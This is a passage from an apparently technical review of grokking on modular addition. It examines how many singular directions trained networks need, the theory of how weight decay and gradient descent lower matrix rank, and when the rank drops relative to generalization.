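Three of the four matrices use about 8 directions, as predicted from four frequencies. The output count reaches this level while test accuracy is rising, and the section on timing covers the order of events. Mehendale and Chopra used the counts to choose the rank limits for their later experiments.

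The MLP input matrix needs about five more directions than predicted. The attention output matrix, which feeds it, has a similar accuracy count of 12.8. A likely reason is that the four attention heads can write the same circle along different directions, so the next matrix has to read more than two directions per frequency.

To test whether any 8 or 13 directions would work as well, Mehendale and Chopra replaced the strongest directions with random subspaces of the same size. With the strongest directions, test accuracy was at least 99.7% for each of the four matrices. With random subspaces, it was 12% for the MLP input matrix, 8% for the MLP output, 6% for the unembedding and 1%, which is chance, for the embedding. The weakest directions did no better, at 1% to 6%.

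Yunis and colleagues ran a coarser version of this control on their image, speech and language networks. These networks had performed well with only the larger half of their singular values, but they did much worse with only the smaller half. The leading directions therefore matter most in larger networks as well. Half is still many directions, though, and the experiment doesn't show that these networks would perform well with only a tenth.

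Deleting directions also shows how many the network needs to stay accurate, which the rank measures don't. In the transformer's embedding, about 30 directions account for 99% of the sum of squared singular values, but fewer than eight are enough to preserve the accuracy. The other 22 or so raise the effective rank but hardly affect the answers. A matrix can also have very low rank for reasons unrelated to generalization. The query matrices had rank 4 in every transformer, including the seven that never generalized. Only the attention from the equals sign affects the answer, so only one query vector matters in each of the four heads, and the gradient never builds more than one direction per head.

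### How growing margins distort the count in the MLP

In the MLP trained with squared error, the two criteria give opposite impressions.

| Step | Test accuracy | Median margin | Accuracy count (of 128) | Output count (of 128) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 67% | 0.025 | 119 | 122 | 116 |
| 12,500 | 96% | 0.105 | 110 | – | 116 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 0.470 | 65 | 122 | 114 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.611 | 89 | 127 | 104 |

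Measured by accuracy, the solution seems to shrink after the onset, from 110 directions to 65. But the output count doesn't fall. It is 122, slightly higher than in an untrained network (116) and about the same as in a network trained on random labels (123). Mehendale and Chopra found equally high output counts on multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113.

The margin accounts for the difference. Suppose a truncation lowers the right output by 0.06 and raises the highest wrong output by 0.05. At step 12,500, the typical margin is 0.105, so these changes are just enough to change the answer. At step 20,000, the same changes leave the right output ahead by 0.36. The experimenter can therefore delete many more directions before any answer changes, even though the outputs depend on those directions as much as before.

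Rangamani's recurrent network also used more frequencies than it needed for full accuracy. It computed its scores with six, but deleting two of them from the unembedding left accuracy at 100%. Deleting a third lowered accuracy to 87%, and a fourth to 28%.

Mehendale and Chopra also tested the directions left out of the accuracy count. At the end of training, they added random noise to the MLP's hidden-layer signals, at 30% of the signals' size. Accuracy fell to 92% when the noise was in the directions included in the count and to 71% when it was in the others, so disturbing directions that a network can do without may still reduce its accuracy.

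After step 20,000, the accuracy count rises again while effective rank falls. Effective rank falls because the strongest 65 directions grow by about half and the other 63 barely change, which makes the singular values more unequal. The accuracy count rises because the hidden units square their input, and the square contains products of strong and weak directions. As the strong directions grow, deleting the weak ones disturbs the outputs more. Keeping only the top 65 gave 99% accuracy at step 20,000 and 58% at the end.

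The final accuracy count of 89 happens to be close to twice the MLP's 45 frequencies, as the two-direction rule would give, but the match does not hold for addition modulo 113. There, the accuracy count is 85, while twice the number of frequencies is 105.

The number of directions a transformer uses can grow again after it generalizes. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tracked the subspaces that two-layer transformers needed for addition modulo 53. These subspaces became low-dimensional at grokking. They grew again when training continued with weight decay, but stayed low-dimensional when weight decay was switched off after grokking. The number of directions in use therefore depends on when in training it is measured, and continued weight decay doesn't always reduce it.

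### What the loss requires

The MLP's high output count follows partly from its training target. A list with a 1 at the right answer s and 0 elsewhere contains every frequency in equal strength:

target(c) = 1/97 + (2/97) Σ cos(2πw(c − s)/97), summed over w = 1 to 48.

The squared length of this list is 1, and each frequency contributes 2/97 of that. Removing one frequency from a network that matches its target therefore changes its outputs by √(2/97), or about 14%. This exceeds the 10% tolerance used in the output count, so the network needs all 48 frequencies.

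Cross-entropy doesn't require this, since any combination of frequencies that gives the right answer a clearly higher score than the others is enough. Mehendale and Chopra retrained the MLP with cross-entropy and found that its output count ended at 81 or 70, depending on the learning rate. The loss therefore explains some of the difference between the two architectures, but these counts are still more than five times the transformer's 13. The MLP's count also fell late, and was still about 120 just after the onset.

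Mehendale and Chopra attribute the remaining gap to architecture. In the transformer, the directions that attention writes to nearly coincide with those that the MLP input matrix reads from, so the hidden layer's input already occupies few dimensions. The one-hot MLP has no earlier stage that could narrow its input. McCracken and colleagues found that a trainable embedding reduces the number of frequencies, which supports this explanation. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the MLP needed a higher learning rate to grok reliably with cross-entropy. A difference in weight decay seems an unlikely cause, though, since matching the transformer's rate of shrinkage left the MLP's final output count at 118.

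### A narrow training path can end at a full-rank matrix

"Low-dimensional" can also describe the path that the weights take during training. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) saved the attention matrices every 100 steps, subtracted their initial values and wrote each difference as one long list of numbers. A singular value decomposition of the stacked lists gives the main directions of the path. In runs that grokked, one direction accounted for 68–83% of the variation. A random walk also concentrates much of its variation in one direction, but the share in these runs was 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk baseline.

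Each direction of the path is a whole matrix, which can have any rank. If training moved a 128 × 128 matrix in a straight line from zero to the identity, the path would have one dimension, but the final matrix would have rank 128. Conversely, a matrix could have rank 1 at every step while its path spanned thousands of dimensions.

Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, found this combination in transformers that learned three tasks at once: a + b, ab and a² + b², all modulo 97. The experiment covered three network sizes and five levels of weight decay, and the transformers grokked in all 15 settings. Two to six path directions were enough to rebuild a network with at least 95% of its original accuracy on every task. Xu then cut the total change in each matrix, from its initial to its final value, to rank 64 in all the transformer's layers at once. Average accuracy fell to between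 3% and 87%. In the smallest network, it was 67% at a weight decay of 0.1 and 3.5% at 1.0.

Xu concludes that the solution is spread across full-rank matrices and that its simple structure is visible only in the training path. This seems to conflict with the 8 to 13 directions that Mehendale and Chopra found, but they truncated the final weights one matrix at a time, while Xu truncated the difference between the final and initial weights in many matrices together.

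The subtraction matters because of weight decay. A matrix that only decays moves in a straight line from its initial value W₀ toward zero. Its path has a single direction, but its total change is a multiple of −W₀, a random matrix of full rank. By the end of Xu's runs, the initial weights had decayed almost completely, so the total change was close to the trained matrix minus W₀. Cutting this difference to rank 64 and adding W₀ back leaves part of W₀ in the network, and would do so even if the trained matrix had rank 10. This remainder could explain why truncation did more damage at higher weight decay, where the trained weights are probably smaller and the remainder is relatively larger.

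A further experiment suggests that these networks are sensitive to small errors in general. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained a transformer on addition and multiplication together and again cut the change in each matrix to rank 64, which reduced accuracy to chance. But accuracy also fell to chance when Xu kept every direction and made the total change 5% smaller or larger. A network this sensitive would probably fail under truncation whatever the rank of its final weights.

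Three tasks may well need more directions than one task does. But if each task used four frequencies, with two directions per frequency, the total would be 24, well below 64. Truncating the final weights of the multi-task networks would show whether they need more directions than single-task networks.

Weight movement concentrated in few directions during training is also a poor sign of generalization. In the three-task networks, a single direction accounted for about 50–55% of the attention matrices' movement in runs that grokked, but 70–80% in runs without weight decay, which memorized the training data and never generalized.

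## Theory of why training lowers rank and why generalization is delayed

Gradient descent and weight decay can lower the rank of a matrix in several ways, which depend on the architecture, the optimizer and the batch size. The theory of late generalization is largely separate. It explains why a network stays at a memorizing solution for a long time before moving to one that generalizes, which need not have low rank.

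Most of the results concern gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero, in which the weights follow a smooth path.

### Growth in a product of matrices

A network without nonlinear functions multiplies its input by N matrices in turn, so they act together as a single matrix W. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out how the singular values of W change under gradient flow. Let g be the pull on a singular value σ, meaning the rate at which the error falls as σ grows. Then

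dσ/dt = N σ^(2 − 2/N) g.

The power σ^(2 − 2/N) comes from the chain rule. Suppose each factor is a single number, σ^(1/N). The product of the other factors is σ^(1 − 1/N), so the gradient for one factor is σ^(1 − 1/N) g. Changing that factor changes the overall product by σ^(1 − 1/N) times the change in the factor. Each of the N factors therefore contributes σ^(2 − 2/N) g.

The table follows two singular values that start at 0.01 and 0.1 under the same constant pull, g = 1.

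| Depth N | Growth rate at 0.01 | Growth rate at 0.1 | Ratio of rates | Smaller value when the larger reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.0065 | 0.139 | 21.5 | 0.024 |

With a single matrix, equal pulls bring the ratio of the two singular values closer to 1, which raises the effective rank. At depth 2, both values grow tenfold in the same time, so their ratio stays at 10 and the effective rank doesn't change. At this depth they separate only if the pulls differ, and then exponentially. At depth 3, the larger value grows by a larger factor even under equal pulls.

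Arora and colleagues tested this on matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. They used random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. When few entries were known, products of three or four matrices recovered the rest more accurately than products of two.

Their results were also evidence against an earlier conjecture that gradient descent on a product of matrices finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. When few matrix entries were known, the products reached a lower effective rank than that solution but a higher nuclear norm. The growth law therefore works differently from a nuclear-norm penalty.

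The derivation assumes that the layers are linear and the factors are balanced, meaning that neighbouring matrices have the same singular values and aligned singular directions. Starting the weights close to zero approximately satisfies the balance condition. The small start also matters because the rank stays low only if most directions never grow. In a grokking run, the weights start at ordinary size in every direction, so something has to remove the directions that the final solution doesn't use.

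### Weight decay on a single matrix

Weight decay can remove them, but only together with the gradient, because decay alone leaves the proportions of the singular values unchanged. For a matrix that enters the network on its own, each singular value follows

dσᵢ/dt = gᵢ − λσᵢ,

where λ is the strength of the decay. If training settles down, the two terms balance and σᵢ = gᵢ/λ. The matrix is then proportional to the gradient that sustains it and has the same rank. Directions without a gradient disappear, while a direction with a weak but steady pull remains at a small size. The data and the rest of the network determine which directions the gradient sustains.

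### Weight decay on a product of two matrices

The result is different when two matrices affect the network only through their product ABᵀ. In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) analysed this case, starting from a known inequality:

‖ABᵀ‖∗ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

The left side is the nuclear norm of the product. On the right, ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, so ordinary weight decay penalizes the right side.

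If a positive number s is written as a product ab, then ½(a² + b²) is smallest when a = b = √s, where it equals s. The same is true of each singular value of a matrix. So when a matrix is written as a product of two others, the smallest possible value of half the sum of their squared entries is the sum of the original matrix's singular values.

The two sides are equal when the factors are balanced, AᵀA = BᵀB. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that this holds at every point where training with decay comes to rest. If G is the negative gradient with respect to the product, the gradient and the decay cancel when

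λA = GB and λB = GᵀA.

Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ and the second by Bᵀ gives λAᵀA = AᵀGB and λBᵀB = BᵀGᵀA. The right-hand sides are transposes of each other, and AᵀA is symmetric, so λAᵀA = λBᵀB.

The factors also become balanced early in training. Under gradient flow, the gradient adds the same amount to AᵀA and BᵀB, so only weight decay changes their difference, which shrinks as e^(−2λt). If each step multiplies the weights by 0.999, as in the standard grokking settings, this difference halves about every 350 steps and falls to 1% of its initial value after about 2,300. From then on, the weight decay penalty on the factors is almost the same as a nuclear-norm penalty on the product.

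This seems to conflict with what one step of decay does. Multiplying both factors by 0.999 multiplies the product by about 0.998 and leaves the proportions of its singular values unchanged, just as for a single matrix. The low-rank effect comes from the gradient. Adding decay to the growth law for N = 2 gives

dσ/dt = 2σ(g − λ).

In a product of matrices, the effects of the pull and of weight decay weaken together as a singular value σ shrinks, so a direction grows if its pull exceeds λ and shrinks toward zero if it doesn't, whatever its current size. In a single matrix, decay weakens as σ shrinks but the effect of the pull doesn't, so any positive pull can hold σ above zero.

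Kobayashi and colleagues illustrate the difference by fitting a matrix with known singular values s. With the loss ½‖ABᵀ − D‖² plus decay on both factors, the pull is s − σ, and the product settles at s − λ, or at zero if s is no larger than λ. A single matrix with the same decay settles at s/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.4:

| Target singular value | Single matrix | Product of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |
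| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| Effective rank | 4.4 | 2.7 |

The target itself has an effective rank of 4.4, which the single matrix keeps.

The equivalence with the nuclear norm applies to the endpoint of training, but the path there can differ. When the gradient of the data loss is zero, weight decay on two factors only rescales their product, whereas a direct nuclear-norm penalty still removes small singular values.

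### Attention and embeddings

In ordinary attention, how much one position attends to another depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, and a head's output depends on the value and output matrices only through theirs. The nuclear-norm result therefore applies to both products in each head.

Kobayashi and colleagues found the expected balance in Llama 2, a trained language model with 7 billion parameters. The paired matrices had nearly matching norms, row by row, and the two sides of the inequality were almost equal. But balance doesn't guarantee low rank, because the penalty removes only directions whose pull is below λ. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the default weight decay left the attention matrices of a 1-billion-parameter model close to full rank.

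The same algebra covers an embedding E followed by a first layer W if the rest of the network depends on E only through the product EW. An MLP on top of an embedding meets this condition. If its first layer has separate weights for the two input numbers, W is both sets side by side. The single-layer transformer doesn't meet this condition, because its number embeddings feed the key and value matrices of all four heads, so the loss depends on several products that share E.

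When two factors are balanced, the singular values of their product are the squares of each factor's singular values, so the product's effective rank equals the squared variant of effective rank for either factor. At step 2,300, the made-up matrix from the first section had an effective rank of 80. If it were one of two balanced factors, their product would have an effective rank of 17. A product can therefore lose most of its effective rank while its factors still appear to have many active directions.

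This could partly explain why the rank of EW fell in AlQuabeh and colleagues' experiments while the rank of E stayed stable. Another possible reason is that E and W balance slowly. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the experiments' lower decay coefficient, also 0.001, plain gradient descent would take about 350,000 steps to halve the imbalance. Until they balance, the first layer can discard directions that the embedding still contains.

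### Layers that ignore the size of their weights

Many recent transformers normalize queries and keys, dividing each vector by its length, so multiplying the query matrix by any positive number doesn't change the network's output. In the preliminary draft *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, Li (2026) worked out how weight decay affects such a layer.

Write the matrix as W = ρΘ, where ρ is its norm and Θ is a matrix of norm one. Changing ρ doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to W. Under gradient flow this leaves

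dρ/dt = −λρ,

while decay has no direct effect on Θ. The layer's function depends only on Θ. If the gradients vanish once the network has memorized its training data, decay continues to shrink the layer without changing any output, and the network stays where it is. A nuclear-norm penalty would still change Θ. Li proposes a decay rule based on this difference, which the section on imposed low rank covers.

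The argument depends on the gradients vanishing, but other layers, such as the unembedding, usually aren't scale-invariant. So when weight decay shrinks their weights, it also shrinks the network's scores, which raises the cross-entropy loss. This makes the gradients nonzero again, including in the normalized layers.

Li also notes that the result is idealized and that decay can still have indirect effects under AdamW and finite steps. One of these is on the speed of learning, because a given update turns Θ further when ρ is small. Under gradient flow, the turning speed is proportional to 1/ρ², so a layer that has shrunk tenfold turns a hundred times as fast for the same slope of the loss. In these layers, weight decay acts more like a rising learning rate than a penalty on rank.

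The single-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues has no normalization layers, so Li's argument doesn't apply to most of the experiments on modular addition.

### Low-rank updates from small batches

For a fully connected layer, the gradient from one training example has rank one because it is the product of a column vector (the error signal) and a row vector (the layer's input). *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) used this fact to bound the rank of trained matrices without any assumption about the data.

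If each step uses B examples, the weights after n steps are the sum of two parts. The first is the old matrix, shrunk by n steps of decay. The second consists of at most nB rank-one pieces. For large n the first part is negligible, so the matrix is close to one of rank nB. Choosing n just large enough gives the theorem: once the matrix's norm has stabilized, the matrix, divided by its norm, is within ε of a matrix with rank at most

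B ln(2/ε) / δ,

where δ is the fraction of the weights that decay removes per step. For layers that process several positions or image patches, the bound is multiplied by their number.

Grokking experiments often use the whole training set at every step. With 2,822 training pairs, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 8.5 million, which excludes nothing because the matrices' rank can't exceed 128. With one example per step, the bound would still be about 3,000. Even then, weight decay would have to shrink the weights by more than 2% at every step, over twenty times the standard rate, to bring the bound below 128.

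The bound is loose because it counts every example's gradient as a new direction. In full-batch training, low rank requires thousands of examples to push the weights along the same few directions. Whether they do depends on the data, which the proof doesn't take into account.

Galanti and colleagues trained image classifiers and found that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay led to lower rank, but that this low-rank bias had only a marginal effect on generalization.

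### Nonlinear networks

The growth law holds for linear networks but can fail in networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) proved that it can fail in a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, trained on two examples.

For nearly every such pair of examples, a first layer of rank one can fit the data. Its two hidden units have exactly opposite weights, so each responds to only one example. But whenever gradient flow reaches zero error, the first layer has rank two if the angle between the two inputs is between 90° and 180°, the targets are linearly independent and the initial weights are small.

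A hidden unit that outputs zero for an example gets no gradient from it. Once each unit responds to a single example, its weights can move only along that example's input. The two units' weights then end up pointing in directions that are different but not opposite. The error became negligible in 79 of 288 simulated runs, and none of those networks had a stable rank near one.

Timor and colleagues also proved a positive result for deep ReLU networks with a single output. Suppose a network with k layers fits the data and no layer has a norm above b. Among deeper networks with K layers that also fit the data, consider the one with the smallest total weight norm. The ratio of a layer's norm to its largest singular value, averaged over that network's layers, is at most b^(k/K). The square of this ratio is the layer's stable rank. For b = 10 and k = 2, if the ratio is similar across layers, the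 stable rank is at most about 21.5 with three layers and 1.6 with twenty. Passing one number through many layers requires the least weight norm when each layer uses a single direction.

A similar bound holds for the network with the largest margin. Both bounds apply only to the best possible solution, which gradient flow isn't guaranteed to reach.

Neither the positive nor the negative result transfers easily to modular addition. The usual networks have few layers and about a hundred possible answers. The known solution also has to pass points on several circles from layer to layer, and a rank-one matrix couldn't preserve even one circle.

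### An early phase and a late phase

In many ReLU networks, shrinking all the weights by a common factor shrinks every score by a common factor, so no answer changes. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that this is a problem for the common view that generalization in grokking begins when weight decay has brought the total norm of the weights into a suitable range. A smaller norm can't by itself make the network generalize. Decay has to change the direction of the weights, which it can do only together with the gradient.

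The theorems cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The weights start at αθ₀, where α is a large number and θ₀ is a fixed set of weights for which the network outputs zero. Training follows gradient flow with a small weight decay λ.

At first the weights stay close to αe^(−λt)θ₀, so they shrink but barely change direction. Because they are large, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the training data. The network therefore behaves like a linear model with features fixed by its initial weights. Such a model, called a kernel predictor, can memorize the training set but generalizes only if those features suit the task.

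This phase ends when the factor αe^(−λt) approaches 1, at about

t = (ln α)/λ.

The network still matches the kernel predictor shortly before this time, but shortly after it the weights satisfy the first-order conditions for the widest margin in classification, or for the smallest norm in regression. As α grows, this transition becomes short compared with the delay, which is why test accuracy rises suddenly.

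Lyu and colleagues connect the delay to rank by applying the theorem to matrix completion. They write a symmetric matrix as UUᵀ − VVᵀ and apply decay to U and V. In the early phase, the network fits the known entries and predicts zero for the rest. In the late phase, minimizing the norm of U and V minimizes the nuclear norm of the matrix, by the same reasoning as for ABᵀ.

The test case was a 97 × 97 multiplication table, which has rank one, with 5% of its entries known. With α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, the formula predicts a delay of about 230,000 steps. In the experiment, training error became small after about ten steps and test error dropped after about a million. The prediction is therefore too low by a factor of about four, while the two drops in error are five orders of magnitude apart.

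Low rank and generalization go together here because the correct answer is a low-rank matrix. Part of the argument remains unproved, because the theorem doesn't show that the point reached at (ln α)/λ has the smallest nuclear norm. A further theorem shows that training eventually recovers a low-rank matrix closely if enough of its entries are known, but it doesn't give the time this takes.

The late phase of training generally favours solutions with a wide margin or a small norm, and whether this improves generalization depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which only the early solution generalizes. Test accuracy reached 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, a pattern they call misgrokking.

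The late solution need not be low-rank either, because the widest margin can require every frequency. A network could memorize first and generalize much later, exactly as this theory describes, and still end with full-rank matrices, as Mehendale and Chopra's one-hot MLPs did.

### Delay with other penalties

Penalties other than weight decay can also delay generalization. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) considers training with learning rate η on a loss plus β times a general penalty h. The penalty can be the nuclear norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, or the usual sum of their squares.

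If β and η are small and the loss satisfies a condition near the starting point that lets gradient descent fit the data quickly, training has two phases. The weights first fit the training data without moving far. The loss gradient then almost vanishes, and the penalty slowly moves the weights toward the solution with the smallest h. This phase takes on the order of 1/(ηβ) steps. If that solution generalizes, the network groks.

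Training with a nuclear norm penalty shows the mechanism most clearly. After memorization, each step shrinks the singular values that the data don't support by roughly ηβ, the learning rate times the penalty strength. Notsawo and colleagues completed a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2 from 70 known entries, with η = 0.1 and β = 0.0001, so each step subtracts about 0.00001. At that rate, an unsupported singular value of 1 would take about 100,000 steps to disappear. The smallest ones vanish first, and the matrix is correct only when all of them are gone. In this model, rank therefore starts to fall soon after memorization and continues falling until the model generalizes.

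The paper's theorem gives the length of the second phase as D²/(ηβκ), where D is the distance still to travel and κ is the required accuracy. This is stated as an exact condition, but it is safer to read it as an upper bound, because the formula grows without limit as κ shrinks, while a singular value that loses a fixed amount per step reaches zero in a fixed number of steps.

A variant of the experiment separates the two phases completely. After each step to minimize the penalty, Notsawo and colleagues moved the matrix to the nearest one that fits every known entry. Training error was therefore zero from the first step, and all further change came from minimizing the penalty among solutions that fit the data. Generalization still came late, so the delay in this problem depends only on the distance between the first solution that fits the data and the one with the smallest penalty, not on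 slow memorization.

Ordinary weight decay fails on the same problem if the matrix isn't written as a product. It leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries, which fills the missing entries with zeros. The test error can still drop abruptly as large initial weights decay, but the network never recovers the matrix. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding". It agrees with the theory of low-rank bias, in which weight decay lowers the nuclear norm of a product of two matrices but not of a single matrix.

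The total norm of the weights is also an unreliable sign of generalization. Notsawo and colleagues trained an MLP with an embedding on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the addition table. A penalty on either the nuclear norm or the absolute weights led to grokking, with a longer delay for smaller ηβ. With the penalty on absolute weights, the network generalized even though the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) rose during training.

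The nuclear norm can also fall while the Euclidean norm rises. Replacing four singular values of 1 with a single singular value of 3 lowers the nuclear norm from 4 to 3 but raises the Euclidean norm from 2 to 3.

### Assumptions that standard grokking runs break

The most general difference between the theory and the experiments is the optimizer. Most of the proofs concern gradient flow or plain gradient descent, but the standard runs use AdamW, which divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size. This can turn a low-rank gradient into a high-rank update. At its first step, Adam keeps little more than the sign of each entry. For example, the 97 × 97 matrix with entries cos(2π(a − b)/97) describes one circle and has rank 2, but the matrix of its signs has rank 97.

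Rescaling also stops the gradient from adding equal amounts to AᵀA and BᵀB, so exact balance isn't guaranteed. Kobayashi and colleagues show that training with AdamW comes to rest at the same points as training with an ordinary penalty of a different strength, but only under simplifying assumptions. The imbalance nevertheless vanished in their small transformers, and vanished faster with stronger decay. The nuclear-norm result therefore has better support under AdamW than the growth law or the batch-size bound.

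A second difference is that the single-layer transformer isn't homogeneous. Scaling its query and key matrices makes attention sharper or flatter instead of multiplying the output, and its residual connections add terms that scale by different powers. MLPs come closer to meeting the homogeneity assumption, but the proof by Lyu and colleagues also requires smooth functions, which excludes ReLU.

The formula (ln α)/λ also requires large initial weights and weak decay, but standard runs use ordinary initial weights and a decay coefficient of 1. At a learning rate of 0.001, the theory's unit of time, 1/(ηλ), is 1,000 steps. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers grokked between steps 6,500 and 21,000. To match the formula, ln α would have to be between 6.5 and 21, which puts α between about 665 and more than a billion. Lyu and colleagues also observed grokking in a two-layer ReLU network with standard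 initial weights, where α = 1 and the formula gives no delay.

The shrinking of the initial weights therefore probably doesn't explain most of the delay in the transformers. Those weights had fallen to 2% of their original size by step 4,000, before any run had grokked. Weight decay still had to remove the memorizing solution, which the gradient had built and continued to sustain. The result of Notsawo and colleagues fits this situation better because it measures the delay from the memorizing solution and doesn't require large initial weights. But it assumes a weak penalty, and its distance D is unknown for a real network.

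Both theories also assume that the late solution generalizes. In matrix completion, this follows from theorems about how many entries determine a low-rank matrix. For modular addition, neither group proves that the network with the smallest norm, or with the smallest nuclear norm, must get the unseen pairs right after fitting 30% of the addition table. They show by experiment that such networks generalize when trained on 40% of it.

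## Timing of the rank drop in weights and embeddings

In the matrix-completion model of Notsawo and colleagues, rank starts to fall soon after memorization and reaches its minimum when the model generalizes. In networks trained on modular addition, rank falls later relative to generalization. In the transformers of Mehendale and Chopra, the fall that accompanies grokking began when test accuracy was already rising, and it was steepest about 900 steps after the onset. Truong found that embeddings took 17,000 to 18,000 steps after the onset to settle. These lags differ by a factor of about twenty, largely because the first is measured to the steepest point of the fall and the second to the point where the embeddings settled.

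### Four dates in one run

A gradual fall has a start, a steepest point and a completion. Each needs a rule, and so does the onset.

| Date | Rule | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Start, transformer | First step of the continuous fall before the steepest point at which rank drops at 20% or more of its top speed | Mehendale and Chopra |
| Start, MLP | First step at which effective rank is 1% below its highest value so far | Mehendale and Chopra |
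| Steepest point | Fastest fall in a moving average over five measurements | Mehendale and Chopra |
| Completion | First step after the onset at which rank has made 90% of its remaining fall | Truong |
| Onset | 95% test accuracy, or 90% median accuracy across seeds | Mehendale and Chopra; Truong |

The accuracy thresholds explain almost none of the disagreement, since the transformer runs reach 90% and 95% accuracy at most a few hundred steps apart. The choice of rank measure shifts every date, as the made-up matrix in the first section showed, but it doesn't explain the disagreement either. Truong's squared variant responds earlier than ordinary effective rank, which should shorten the lag, yet Truong reports the longer lag.

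### The transformer's drop tracks the onset

In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the timing of the rank drop tracks the onset of generalization rather than memorization. All 29 networks that grokked had fitted their training pairs by step 250, but the onset of generalization ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. If rank fell at a fixed delay after memorization, its steepest drop would come at about the same step in every run. Instead, the step of the steepest drop moved almost one for one with the onset, with a correlation of 0.99 and a fitted slope of 1.02.

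The steepest point, measured on the MLP input matrix, came an average of 905 steps after the onset, with a standard deviation of 506. It came after the onset in 27 runs, at the onset in one, and 250 steps before it in one. Mehendale and Chopra chose the measure using the first 15 seeds, then trained 15 more as a check. The average lag was 964 steps in the first group and 850 in the second.

Smoothing could distort a lag this short, because the networks were measured only every 250 steps and the moving average spans five measurements. On artificial curves, the method placed a 1,000-step ramp correctly but a sudden jump 500 steps too early. Any bias of this kind makes the measured lag too short.

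The drop started 1,888 steps before the onset on average, when test accuracy was about 34%. In 28 of the 29 runs it started after accuracy had first reached 10%, typically 1,750 steps after. Three of those 28 are uninformative, because their accuracy first reached 10% in a brief fluctuation at step 500. In 25 runs the drop started before accuracy reached 50%.

The transformer's rank starts to fall partway through the rise in accuracy, and 63% of the fall comes after accuracy reaches 95%. The start of the fall is the least certain of these times, because the 20% rule doesn't count a slow early decline and accuracy is a coarse measure of progress. A network can improve for some time before its highest-scoring answer changes.

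### How the decay of random weights confuses the dates

These figures leave out the first 4,000 steps, when the decay of the random initial weights removes much of the effective rank. Including those steps reverses the result. About two thirds of the MLP input matrix's total fall comes before the onset when measured from step 0, compared with 37% when measured from the plateau that follows the early decay. For the embedding, Mehendale and Chopra give only the figure measured from step 0, which is 78% before the onset.

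The early decay can also be mistaken for a warning of grokking. Mehendale and Chopra measured how concentrated the singular values of the MLP input matrix are, using a score closely related to the participation ratio. With the first 5,000 steps as a baseline, the score rose past its alarm level before the onset of grokking in all 14 networks that grokked, but it also rose past that level in all seven that never did.

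Excluding the first 4,000 steps also hides any fall in rank that learning caused in that period. Comparing runs at the same step avoids this problem, because their initial weights have decayed equally. The table gives the number of singular directions that hold 99% of a matrix's squared size, for runs with a weight decay of 1.0.

| Step | Runs | MLP input matrix | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 that had yet to reach their onset | 77.2 | 47.8 |
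| 10,000 | 12 past their onset | 42.8 | 39.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 that never grokked | 84 | 52 |
| 15,000 | 8 that had yet to reach their onset | 67.2 | 43.5 |
| 15,000 | 21 past their onset | 22.4 | 32.1 |
| 15,000 | 1 that never grokked | 81 | 45 |

At step 5,000, the networks that would later grok averaged 73.5 directions in the MLP input matrix, and the one that never did had 75, so rank at that point did not indicate which networks would generalize. At step 15,000, the networks past the onset of grokking had about a third as many directions as those that had not reached it. The embedding showed the same pattern more weakly.

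### The outputs narrow before the rank falls

The output count shows when the network stops depending on most of a matrix's directions, which is a different change. Mehendale and Chopra calculated the count every 250 steps for the embedding, the unembedding and the two MLP matrices.

| Steps from the onset | Test accuracy | Output counts of the four matrices | MLP input matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
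| −3,000 | 16% | 27–53 | 28.0 |
| −500 | 82% | 17–24 | 18.3 |
| 0 | 97% | 11–17 | 15.9 |
| +3,000 | 100% | 9–14 | 13.8 |

They compared these counts with two tests that Nanda and colleagues had devised. The first keeps only the parts of the output scores that belong to the embedding's strongest frequencies. Its loss on the training pairs falls as the circles become able to do the task alone. The second test removes those parts and keeps the rest, so its loss rises as the network loses its memorized answers. Averaged over the 29 runs, the events came in this order:

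| Event | Steps from the onset |
|---|---|
| Loss with only the circles is half-way down | −1,966 |
| Effective rank of the MLP input matrix starts to drop | −1,888 |
| Loss without the circles is half-way up | −1,026 |
| Output count of the MLP output matrix is half-way down | −957 |
| Output count of the MLP input matrix is half-way down | −862 |
| Output count of the unembedding is half-way down | −741 |
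| Output count of the embedding is half-way down | +26 |
| Effective rank of the MLP input matrix falls fastest | +905 |

The circles can do much of the computation before most of the narrowing happens. The output counts then fall as the memorized answers disappear. The effective rank of the MLP input matrix falls fastest almost 1,800 steps after the output count has fallen halfway.

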